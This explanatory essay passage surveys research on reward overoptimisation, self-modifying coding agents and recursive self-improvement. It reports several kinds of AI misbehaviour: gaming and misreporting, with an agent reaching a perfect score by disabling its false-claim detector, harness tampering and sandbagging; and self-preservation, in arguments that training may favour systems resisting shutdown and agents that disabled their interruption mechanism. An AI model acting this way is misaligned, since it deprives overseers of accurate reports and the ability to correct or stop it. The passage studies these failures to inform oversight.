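Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is the new probability of an answer x, Q(x) is the old one, and log is the natural logarithm. If the refund agent used to refuse half of all requests and now refuses 90%, then D = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. For best-of-n selection, D is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000. They reported their results in terms of d, the square root of D, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

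The gold score rose at first and then fell. It followed the curve d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at the beginning, and β sets how fast that improvement reverses.

With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The team fitted the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

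If a proxy's best-of-n peak were at 1,000 answers, the formula implies that it would take about 50 billion answers to erase the gain. Hardly anyone would sample that many by accident. Reinforcement learning is different because each step starts where the last one ended. In the experiment, D grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A long training run could therefore go well past the peak.

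Larger proxies and more comparisons made the decline gentler, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Making the language model larger hardly moved the peak. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

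The experiment's particular numbers are now mostly of historical interest. It used models of the GPT-3 generation, and one reward model may resemble another more than either resembles a person. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which the model actively manipulates the measure, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it.

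The cause of the decline is also somewhat uncertain. Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that two openly available reward models gave to tens of thousands of sampled texts, and found mostly light tails. If the errors were also independent of quality, the gold score shouldn't have fallen. They suspect that the errors are not independent, because text with an inflated reward tends to have features that people dislike.

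### What work in 2025 and 2026 has changed

A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), still describes overoptimisation as a rise and then a fall in true reward. It adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, with diminishing returns. According to a formula Gao and colleagues had derived earlier, splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the final true reward. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from 50 to 100, which requires 50 extra rounds of human judgements.

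*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) works out how much optimization pressure is safe for a given amount of human feedback. In its model, the true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller term sets the limit. A developer who keeps K well below log M wastes good data, while raising K well above log M adds no reliable gain and risks making the model worse.

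They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The formula implies that collecting more human feedback is a slow way to fix a measure. A thousandfold increase in comparisons, from 1,000 to a million, doubles log M, so the best achievable gain rises by a factor of √2, or only 41%.

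The curve's shape may vary more than the 2022 results suggest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward has exactly one turning point as selection gets stronger. That point can be either a peak or a trough, where true reward falls and then recovers.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with a few possible outputs and two flawed proxies. The first proxy overrates some poor outputs that are rare at the start, and selection raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 before true reward falls to 0.10. The second overrates an output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start. Developers therefore can't assume that early optimisation is safe.

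KL divergence isn't a dependable measure of how far optimisation has gone either. Gao and colleagues had already warned against using it to compare different methods. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that it can mislead even within one method. The experiments used a form of training without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A model with 2.8 billion parameters became severely overoptimised, while models from the same family with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed no immediate collapse at similar KL values. Well-tuned training that kept the penalty stayed stable.

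### From imperfect training to loss of control

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use results like these to argue for limiting how hard anyone optimises general-purpose AI. They first observe that training never produces a model that fully meets its objective. A model of finite size can only approximate the ideal solution, its training data are a finite sample of the situations it will meet, and training ends before finding the best settings.

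They also argue that even perfect training would optimize for the wrong thing, because a training objective has to be an explicit mathematical function, while what people want is vague and varies with context and from person to person. Both points are hard to dispute, but on their own they show only that there is some gap between what developers intend and what they get. Many instruments are useful despite such a gap, including a thermometer that always reads half a degree too high.

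The argument depends mostly on its next step, the claim that strong optimisation will make the gap matter. Maier and colleagues reason that a general-purpose system can depart from people's wishes in many ways that its objective does not rule out, so large errors are likely. They consider it a plausible default that more optimisation does harm.

This claim is much less secure, because the mathematics behind it covers only particular families of distributions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when errors follow a bell curve, and harm when errors have a thicker power-law tail than the goal. Nobody has shown that the errors of today's reward models have such tails, and those of the two models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed not to. Developers cannot rule out the harmful case, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't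 make that case likely.

Maier and colleagues then claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because doing so would require a mathematical description of the true goal. Gao and colleagues did predict how quality would change under stronger selection, but they had a gold model that could score any number of answers. A developer who relies on people can ask them to judge the system's output as selection gets stronger, but this reveals the peak in quality only after the system has passed it, and it uses up scarce review time.

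Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so training for high performance over long tasks may favour systems that do both. Training may also favour systems that resist the people who can switch them off, because those people limit how well the systems can score. If such a system has the wrong goal, people eventually lose control permanently.

This requires far more than Goodhart's law, since an overoptimised chatbot may only write long, dull answers. But the practical conclusion that developers should limit optimisation beforehand, for example by stopping early, can hold without the last step. It requires only that the breaking point is unknown and that overshooting it is worse than stopping short.

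### Better search towards a flawed target

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, studied how quickly a system moves, rather than how far, which Gao and colleagues had studied. In their model of agent-directed evolution, an AI agent creates several variants of its own behaviour in each generation. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to a target, and learning then moves that variant closer. In this model, generating more variants always speeds up adaptation, but each extra variant adds less than the one before.

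The theorem concerns an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent's score against that target improves at exactly the rate it would with a correct target, and more variants still speed it up. But the agent's shortfall against the correct target settles at a fixed level above zero.

Suppose the refund agent should approve 60% of borderline claims and currently approves 40%, but the evaluator treats 90% as ideal and so records every move towards 90% as progress. If each update closes 30% of the remaining distance to 90%, the approval rate goes from 40% to 55%, 66%, 73%, 78% and 82%. The first update is an improvement, but after the fifth the agent is further from 60% than when it started. If a wider search closes half the remaining distance with each update, the rate goes to 65%, 78% and 84%, and the agent is worse than at the start after only three updates.

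This result follows partly from the assumptions, since an agent pulled towards the wrong target will end up there. Extra search can increase the evaluator's error in the reward-model experiments, but it does not here. The useful lesson is that better search leaves supervisors less time to notice that the target is wrong, three updates instead of five.

The model has one corrective force. Agents whose behaviour suits the environment multiply faster, whatever the evaluator reports, so they eventually take over if some exist at the start. How long this takes depends on how much the error slows the other agents' multiplication. With a true optimum of 60%, the population's shortfall eventually halves about every generation if the target is 90%, but only about every 400 generations if the target is 62%. Small errors do less damage, but they can persist for a very long time. Lo and Zhao conclude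 that human oversight and evaluation independent of the agent must keep pace with autonomous development.

### When an imperfect measure is good enough

One objection is that nearly all measures are imperfect and many still work. Universities select students by exam results and get better students than they would by lottery. Reward models have obvious flaws, but training on them has made chatbots much more useful. These successes would not happen if Goodhart's law meant that turning a measure into a target always ruins it.

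The objection is right about moderate pressure, and theory supports it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a flawed reward will bring about catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves what it calls Goldilocks' law: however little of this information is available, some flawed reward would lead a sufficiently constrained agent to improve on the present state of affairs. But the law guarantees only that such a reward exists, and the developer may have chosen a different one.

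An imperfect measure is most likely to work when its errors are modest and mostly unrelated to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that some dependence between the goal and the error is tolerable if both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. In that case, the goal keeps improving as the score rises, even though the correlation between them shrinks to zero among the top scorers. They call this benign Goodhart. So if the score no longer distinguishes between the best candidates, a supervisor has a reason to look more closely but no proof of harm.

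It also helps if the system's behaviour stays within the range where people originally checked the measure. *Embedded Agency* explains that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and that optimising too hard takes a system out of the typical range. Aouad and colleagues found that the optimisation pressure has to suit the amount of human feedback behind the measure. Nobody, including the system itself, should be able to manipulate the score, and agents that can rewrite their own code may not meet this condition.

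Frequent updates make it difficult to tell whether pressure is moderate. Suppose a company releases 100 updates, and each moves the model a distance of 0.1 from the previous version, a KL divergence of 0.01. Each update looks trivial, but if the distances add up, as Gao and colleagues assumed for repeated rounds of training, the hundredth version is a distance of 10 from the original, a divergence of 100. Limiting the size of each update would not prevent this, so the company would also have to compare each version with the last one that people had thoroughly checked.

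### What a supervisor sees

The worst feature of overoptimisation for supervisors is that the score usually keeps rising. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a flawed reward. The flawed reward climbed during training, while the true reward, based on whether the answers were right, stayed near zero. On 320 questions held back from training, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only four right that it had previously got wrong.

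The decline began early in the 476-step run. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% as the reward increased. Meanwhile, the model's answers were starting to look more convincing. By the end of the run, they were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and more legal jargon.

A supervisor who saw only the reward would have reported a successful training run. An alarm for falling scores would not have gone off, and a rule to keep the highest-scoring version would have selected a badly damaged one. Skimming the answers might not have helped either, since they looked more like a lawyer's work than before. Checking even a small random sample of answers against the law would have exposed a fault this large, but that takes expert time and has to be repeated for every new version of the model.

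## Experiments with systems that rewrite their own code

In the reward-model experiments of 2022, people decided how to optimise the model, and the model only supplied answers. Some newer agents do both jobs, proposing and making changes to their own code and then running the new version. This is a harder test of the second premise, that scores do not reveal the faults that matter, because a program that can edit itself may also be able to interfere with how people measure it.

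### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The best-known design is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. The newer machine tests each rewrite instead of proving that it helps, and "Darwin" refers to the large population of variants it keeps.

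Each variant is a coding agent, made of ordinary Python code wrapped around a language model. The code determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. The machine rewrites this code and leaves the model itself alone. One round has five steps:

1. Choose a parent. A fixed rule draws an agent from an archive, which at first contains only the original. Higher scores improve an agent's chances and having many working offspring reduces them, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
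2. Diagnose its failures. The parent goes through the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. Edit the code. The parent treats the proposal as a programming job and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent. It tries ten programming tasks, and goes on to a larger set if it does well enough.
5. Keep the variant. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

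The first agent could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Its descendants gained the ability to replace a single passage in a file, make several attempts at a task, and have a model pick the best one. Keeping the weaker variants helped in one run, where the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

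The Polyglot figure comes from the full benchmark, where the gain was 16.5 percentage points. On the 50 tasks that the machine had used to compare variants, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. The gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller. Regressional Goodhart predicts some shrinkage of this kind.

Most of the gain looks genuine, though. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, against 14.2% for the original. When the researchers switched both agents to a newer language model, the original solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The score was a fair guide to plain programming ability, so these results give little support to the second premise.

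### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself only because its tasks and its self-improvement are both programming. An agent that learned to write better poetry would be no better at editing its own code. The researchers wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a proposed code change, and the machine can't alter it.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can rewrite itself too. If the online shop's refund agent worked like a Darwin Gödel Machine, it would revise its own instructions by following a checklist from the engineers, whereas if it were a hyperagent, it could also revise the checklist.

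Hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 on Polyglot in 80 rounds. This gain of 18 percentage points was about the same as the older machine's, although nobody had tailored the hyperagents' design to programming.

The most striking gain was in paper review, where the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but the first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. Notes that an agent kept during one run imply that conferences had accepted about half the papers in its training set, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The improvement in judgement is therefore closer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

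Even that comparison is uncertain. The final score of 0.710 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750. An existing AI reviewer scored 0.630. A Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand scored 0.590, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' score. A supervisor who saw only the score climb from zero to 0.710 would have badly overestimated how much the system had learned about judging papers.

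The ability to rewrite the meta agent mattered. When the researchers made the original meta agent do all the rewriting, the median score on paper review stayed at 0.0. It also stayed at 0.0 when they removed the archive and let each new version replace the last.

They then tested whether a better improvement procedure would help in a new field. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 attempts to produce a good grader of olympiad mathematics. The best graders gained 0.630 in accuracy over their starting point, compared with 0.0 with the original meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent produced a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent produced a gain of 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure.

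The starting score was again zero, for the original agent again because of the answer format, so this figure also overstates what the agents learned about mathematics. The advantage came mostly early on. In a longer experiment with 200 rounds and editable meta agents, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch 0.610, a difference that could be chance.

The evolved meta agents had added several things to themselves, including a record of past scores and a memory of lessons learned. In one entry, an agent noted that accuracy on paper review had dropped to 52% because the latest version accepted 94% of papers. It attributed this to an earlier change that had overcorrected, and set out stricter criteria for the next version. Notes like these could save a human reviewer a great deal of time, but the reviewer still has to compare them with the code because they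 are the agent's own account of what it did.

### A perfect score without solving the problem

Zhang and colleagues also tried the Darwin Gödel Machine on a safety problem. Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool when they haven't. For instance, a coding agent may report that all the tests passed when it never ran them. The researchers built an automatic detector for such false claims and ran the machine for 150 rounds. The top score, for agents that avoided false claims, was 2.

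One variant reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent, but it did so by defeating the detector, without solving the problem. Another variant made real progress and scored 1.67, so a rule that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have discarded the better one.

The system made a change that stopped the measure from working. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues had thought their models too weak to show. Scoring each agent on more than three tasks would probably not have helped, because once a detector stops working, a clean result on 3,000 tasks is no better evidence than a clean result on three.

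In this case, the agents could not see the checking functions while they rewrote themselves. This kind of gaming was more frequent in runs where they could, so hiding the checks is worth doing, even though it did not prevent the problem here. The researchers noticed the problem themselves and could identify the modification responsible because the archive records every variant's ancestry.

### How often self-modifying agents game their scores

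In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had an AI model audit the published code changes from several self-improving systems. The model flagged at least one integrity problem in 63.1% of rounds with the Darwin Gödel Machine and 73.6% of rounds with hyperagents.

In trials with planted edits, the auditor caught 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a round contained ten harmless edits and each had a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag 48% of clean rounds. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because each planted harmless edit sat where a bad one could have gone and appeared to do the same job. The audit also counts an edit as a problem whether or not it raised the score. It is therefore good evidence that humans have plenty to look into, but weaker evidence about how often the published scores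 were wrong.

Its finding about inheritance is more worrying, because a fault in one of these agents can pass to every descendant instead of staying in one place as it would in an ordinary program. Some problems introduced in the first ten rounds were still present at the end of runs of 80 to 100 rounds. The final best agents had an average of 3.5 flagged problems in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents.

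More optimisation may also mean more gaming. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly improve other programs, not themselves. The visible score had risen without any gain on the real task in 26.4% of cases after 10 steps and in 57.8% after 100.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let it run by itself for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. To be accepted, a rewrite had to raise the agent's grade on data the agent never saw while it worked.

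The researchers then tested for reward hacking on writing faster code for graphics chips, a kind of task that had not been part of the run. They counted how often an agent's speed-up on an isolated test failed to carry over to real use. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent (about 21 of 38 cases) to 32% for the last (about 12), although nobody had asked for this. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years gamed about 15. The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the last agent's lead of three cases over the human design could easily be luck.

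Rewriting its own code does not always make an agent more inclined to game its score. Secrecy can't fully explain the difference between the two systems, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector was hidden, as was AIDE²'s grade. A likelier reason is that AIDE²'s grade was harder to fake, because it depended on how well finished work performed on new data. The detector looked for signs of bad behaviour, and if it finds none, either the behaviour has stopped or the detector no longer picks it up.

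### Which parts a system may edit

All three systems could rewrite a good deal of themselves, but none could rewrite everything.

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does the tasks | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes changes | Partly editable | Editable | Fixed in the main run |
| Rule for choosing which version to build on | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments | Fixed |
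| Evaluation | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Underlying language model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Each fixed part makes supervision easier. With a fixed evaluation, people can compare scores from rounds 1 and 80 because they mean roughly the same thing. With a fixed language model, what people have learned about its knowledge and typical behavior still largely applies, and the model limits what better code can achieve. The agents also ran in sandboxes, closed computing environments with time limits, which they had no permission to change.

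The fixed selection rule is also short enough for anyone to check. In Hyperagents, an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n), where α is its score, m is the average of the top three scores, and n is its number of working offspring. If the archive holds three agents with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and they have four, one and no working offspring, their chances are about 22%, 38% and 40%. The lowest-scoring agent is the most likely to be chosen because it has no working offspring yet.

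In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite this rule too, starting from purely random choice. Within a few rounds, every run had replaced random choice with a version of a standard formula for balancing promising options against untried ones. Later rules became much more elaborate. The average test score was 0.491 with the self-written rules, 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the simple handmade rule. None of the differences was statistically significant, so giving up the handmade rule, which people could read, brought no measurable benefit.

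The boundary between an agent and its evaluation can also be less firm than it appears. In AIDE², the scoring script for one task had a bug that made it crash on every test case if a single one failed. The final agent added a small patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it, and the patch does seem to have been an improvement. Still, the agent had changed how its own work was scored. A rising score would look the same after a repair as after tampering, so a person would have to read the patch to tell which had happened.

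*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that a fixed evaluation is a weakness because it exposes a system to reward hacking, biased judges, and benchmarks that become too easy to tell good versions from better ones. Its design lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but a new evaluator can take over only after a check against correct answers that do not depend on any evaluator. Supervisors of such a system would have less to protect, but they would have to protect the set of correct answers very well, since it takes over the role of the fixed evaluation.

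Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, instead removed tests on programming tasks from the loop, because they were concerned about the cost of testing and about agents adapting to one benchmark. Their system explores several modifications and merges the useful mechanisms. An agent has no task score to game while it evolves, but people also can't use one to catch a bad change during the process, so they have to find it afterwards.

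The *Hyperagents* team kept the evaluation fixed partly for safety, but they regard this as a limit to overcome. They suggest that future systems could gradually modify their own evaluation, the environment they run in, and eventually their hardware. Each of these changes would remove something that supervisors now use to judge the rest of the system.

### Whether people can keep up

Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that safeguards such as sandboxes may come under strain as the systems grow more capable. They also write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". In their experiments, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

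A system that improves at a steady pace can still outpace an auditor who works more slowly. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench produced 80 versions in about two weeks, or nearly six a day. An engineer who needed half a day to check each one, and took no days off, would have checked 28 in that time. The other 52 would have gone unchecked even if the system had produced versions at a constant rate.

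The amount of review work depends heavily on what people decide to check. AIDE² produced about 12 proposals a day but adopted fewer than one a day, so a single engineer could have read every rewrite that took effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps nearly every working variant as a possible parent, so its full archive is much harder to review. Someone who wanted to use only the final agent could still limit their review to the changes along its line of descent.

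Reading the changes may not be enough to understand them. Srikanth and colleagues found their final agents complex and hard to interpret, and could not tell which components improved performance and which were left over from earlier rounds. One component was a rule to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on the test runs, they found it had never changed a choice. An auditor who read the code without running that check might have thought the safeguard worked.

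In their broad survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) describe a possible outcome they call "oversight loss", in which human or automated supervisors fail to reliably detect, constrain or reverse harmful behaviour as a self-improving system becomes more capable. They expect human evaluation to fall behind because the improvement process can run by itself, while evaluation remains slow and costly.

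The experiments so far bear mainly on detection, the first part of that definition. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector failed, and people caught what it missed. There was never serious doubt that the researchers could constrain the agents and reverse their changes, because the agents ran in sandboxes and the researchers could discard any variant. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents the machine produced. For the more alarming possibilities, the survey relies on separate studies of other systems, including agents that learned to disable the mechanism meant to interrupt them and models that deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

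The main safeguard that Yang and colleagues describe is to test for dangerous abilities and halt the loop when a system crosses a threshold. They concede that a reassuring result does not prove the system is safe, because a model may hide what it can do. Tests can also fail without deliberate hiding. In the false-tool-use case, selection for a high score was enough to produce an agent that passed a safety test by disabling it, and a threshold based on that test would have let the loop continue.

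## Whether improvements speed up further improvements

The third premise is that improvement will continue at the same pace or speed up. If it slowed, supervisors who had fallen behind could eventually catch up. In the experiments, the self-modifying agents' performance levelled off within a few hundred rounds, but they could rewrite only the code around a fixed language model. Recursive self-improvement at AI companies also replaces the language model.

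The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known description of this loop in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" far better than any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument leaves out how hard each new design is to find. A machine that is twice as good at research will make slower progress than its predecessor if the next improvement takes three times as much work.

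### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a model around this comparison. Epidemiologists ask how many new infections each infection causes, and Burtsev asks much the same about improvements. The answer is a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, with three ingredients:

- *a* is the research gain from better AI, meaning how much a small improvement would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way.
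- χ (chi) is the share of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives the development process. Some of it disappears when new ideas fail their tests, wait for computing time or never reach the next model.
- σ (sigma) is the rate at which progress gets harder as capability advances.

The model measures capability by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. Suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, so that those tasks cost it 1% less. If a = 1.2 and χ = 0.9, research productivity rises by 1.2% × 0.9, or 1.08%. The laboratory has also used up some of the easier ideas, and if σ = 0.8, this lowers productivity by 0.8%. The gain is larger than the loss, so research goes a little faster and the lead grows. R is the ratio of the gain to the loss, 1.08/0.8, or 1.35.

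If χ falls to 0.6, a productivity gain of only 0.72% gets through, which does not make up for the 0.8% loss. R is then 0.9, and the lead shrinks. With these values of a and σ, the tipping point is at χ ≈ 0.67.

R determines whether improvements amplify one another, and the length of the development cycle limits how fast they do so. An improvement cannot help research until someone has trained, tested and deployed a model that contains it. Burtsev shows that however much research a laboratory does, the growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the length of the cycle. With R = 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the limit is ln(1.5)/0.5, or about 0.81 a year, which gives a doubling time of about ten months. At that limit, the lead is 1.5 times as large after six months and 2.25 times as large after a year. A three-month cycle would cut the doubling time to about five months. Extra computing power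 would reduce it only by shortening the cycle.

### Human review as a brake and a cost

Human review enters this model twice. It takes time, which lengthens the cycle, and Burtsev lists it among the bottlenecks that can lower χ.

Delaying improvements has a different effect from blocking them. Suppose reviewers add three months to the half-year cycle but let every improvement through. The fastest possible doubling then takes 15 months instead of ten, but R is still 1.5, so improvements keep amplifying. If reviewers instead add no time but block a third of the gain that used to get through, R falls to 1 and the amplification stops. A mandatory waiting period would therefore give supervisors more time but would not stop the amplification.

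When people must approve every change, review can hold back a larger share of changes as more are proposed, without anyone deciding that it should. The online shop's staff can review 25 changes a day. If engineers and agents propose 40, a little over 60% get through; if they propose 400, about 6% do. The share of the potential gain that gets through would probably fall too, but by less, because sensible reviewers would start with the most valuable changes. Review does not limit improvement in this way if changes take effect before anyone reads them.

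However, reviewers delay good improvements along with bad ones. A company whose code review has become a bottleneck, as Anthropic's has, could raise χ and shorten its cycle by reviewing less, and so could its competitors. The temptation to do this is strong, and it grows with a, because the better the AI is, the more a company loses with each day of delay.

Still, less review does not always raise χ. Burtsev points out that a process can involve people heavily and still transmit most of the gain if they evaluate the AI's work efficiently. A highly autonomous process can transmit very little if its output keeps failing evaluation. A reviewer also protects some of the gain by stopping a change that would have damaged the next model.

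### Why fast progress does not settle the question

In Burtsev's basic model, more money, staff or computing power speeds up progress without changing R, because the laboratory makes discoveries faster but also uses up the easy ones faster. A laboratory with R = 0.9 that doubles its research effort will improve its models about twice as fast for a while. Its benchmark scores will climb steeply, although each improvement still contributes too little to offset the growing difficulty of the next.

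Growth above the threshold can also be too slow for anyone to distinguish from the ups and downs of ordinary progress. Suppose R is 1.1, the cycle length τ is half a year, and research is getting harder at a rate vσ of 0.5 a year, where v is the current speed of progress. Burtsev's approximation for growth near the threshold, vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ), then gives about 4% a year, so a lead would take nearly 18 years to double.

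A steady pace is hard to interpret too. Suppose a laboratory hands most of its coding to AI and its test scores still rise in a straight line. AI may be contributing little, or, if research is getting harder, it may be doing some of the extra work needed to keep up that pace. The scores alone don't show how much of the progress comes from AI and how much from new staff and chips. Burtsev therefore wants estimates of the gain and of the growing difficulty across successive development cycles, rather than the slope of a benchmark.

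R also changes over time. As a research approach nears its limit, σ rises and R falls, until somebody finds a new approach. Burtsev simulated this with several values of a. The case with no feedback was set so that AI reaches a level labelled AGI after 24 years, in line with surveys of experts. The peak values of R below follow from the formula.

| Research gain from better AI (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
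|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, since Burtsev chose the values of a and concedes that no direct measurements constrain them. In the middle row, R only just exceeds 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, yet AGI arrives in little more than half the time. Even in the second row, where R never comes near 1, the later interval is about 19 years shorter. Supervisors could therefore lose much of the time they were counting on even without an explosion.

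A company whose own R is below 1 might also be wrongly reassured. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. The R for the pair is then 1.1. Burtsev proves the general result for networks of any size.

The third premise therefore does not depend on R exceeding 1. If reviewers are already behind, they will fall further behind each month even if changes keep arriving at the present rate. An R above 1 would make matters worse, because any fixed increase in review capacity would help only temporarily.

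### When growth would run away

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, study a more extreme possibility, in which capability would become infinite in a finite time. They assume that capability, I, grows at a rate of at least cIᵖ, where c is a constant and p is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%.

If p stays above 1, capability under the growth formula becomes infinite no later than I₀^(1−p)/(c(p − 1)), where I₀ is the starting capability. If I₀ is 1, c is 0.5 a year and p is 1.5, that limit is four years. With the same c but p equal to 1, capability doubles about every 1.4 years and never becomes infinite.

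This condition is much stricter than Burtsev's. An R above 1 means small gains are currently amplifying, whereas a runaway requires p to stay above 1 throughout the system's improvement. Jafari and colleagues also derive ceilings from electrical power, cooling, memory and bandwidth, any of which could prevent a runaway.

A system can outpace its supervisors even without a runaway. If p equals 1 and capability doubles every 1.4 years, it rises 32-fold in seven years, while a review team that grows by 10% a year does not quite double.

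p is also hard to measure because its value depends on the scale. A test score that rises by ten points every year has a p of 0. On a scale where each extra ten points counts as a doubling, the same progress has a p of 1. Jafari and colleagues choose a scale based on the errors that models make on a set of tests, but it is hard to see why that scale would be more correct than another.

### From lines of code to research speed

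Companies publish figures on how much work AI does, but they do not publish R. Estimating the pace of research from those figures takes several uncertain steps.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated what the figure might imply for the pace of research. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula implies that each researcher's output would be multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so the overall pace would rise by less. If that pace is proportional to researchers' output raised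 to the power 0.55, it would be multiplied by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

AI also tends to write longer code. Kwa's rough central estimate, from an earlier trial, is that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold, and the same two steps then give an overall speedup of 1.5 times. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute the assumptions, and AI may well help with more than code. Even so, the calculation is a good reason not to treat an eightfold increase in code as anything close to an eightfold increase in progress.

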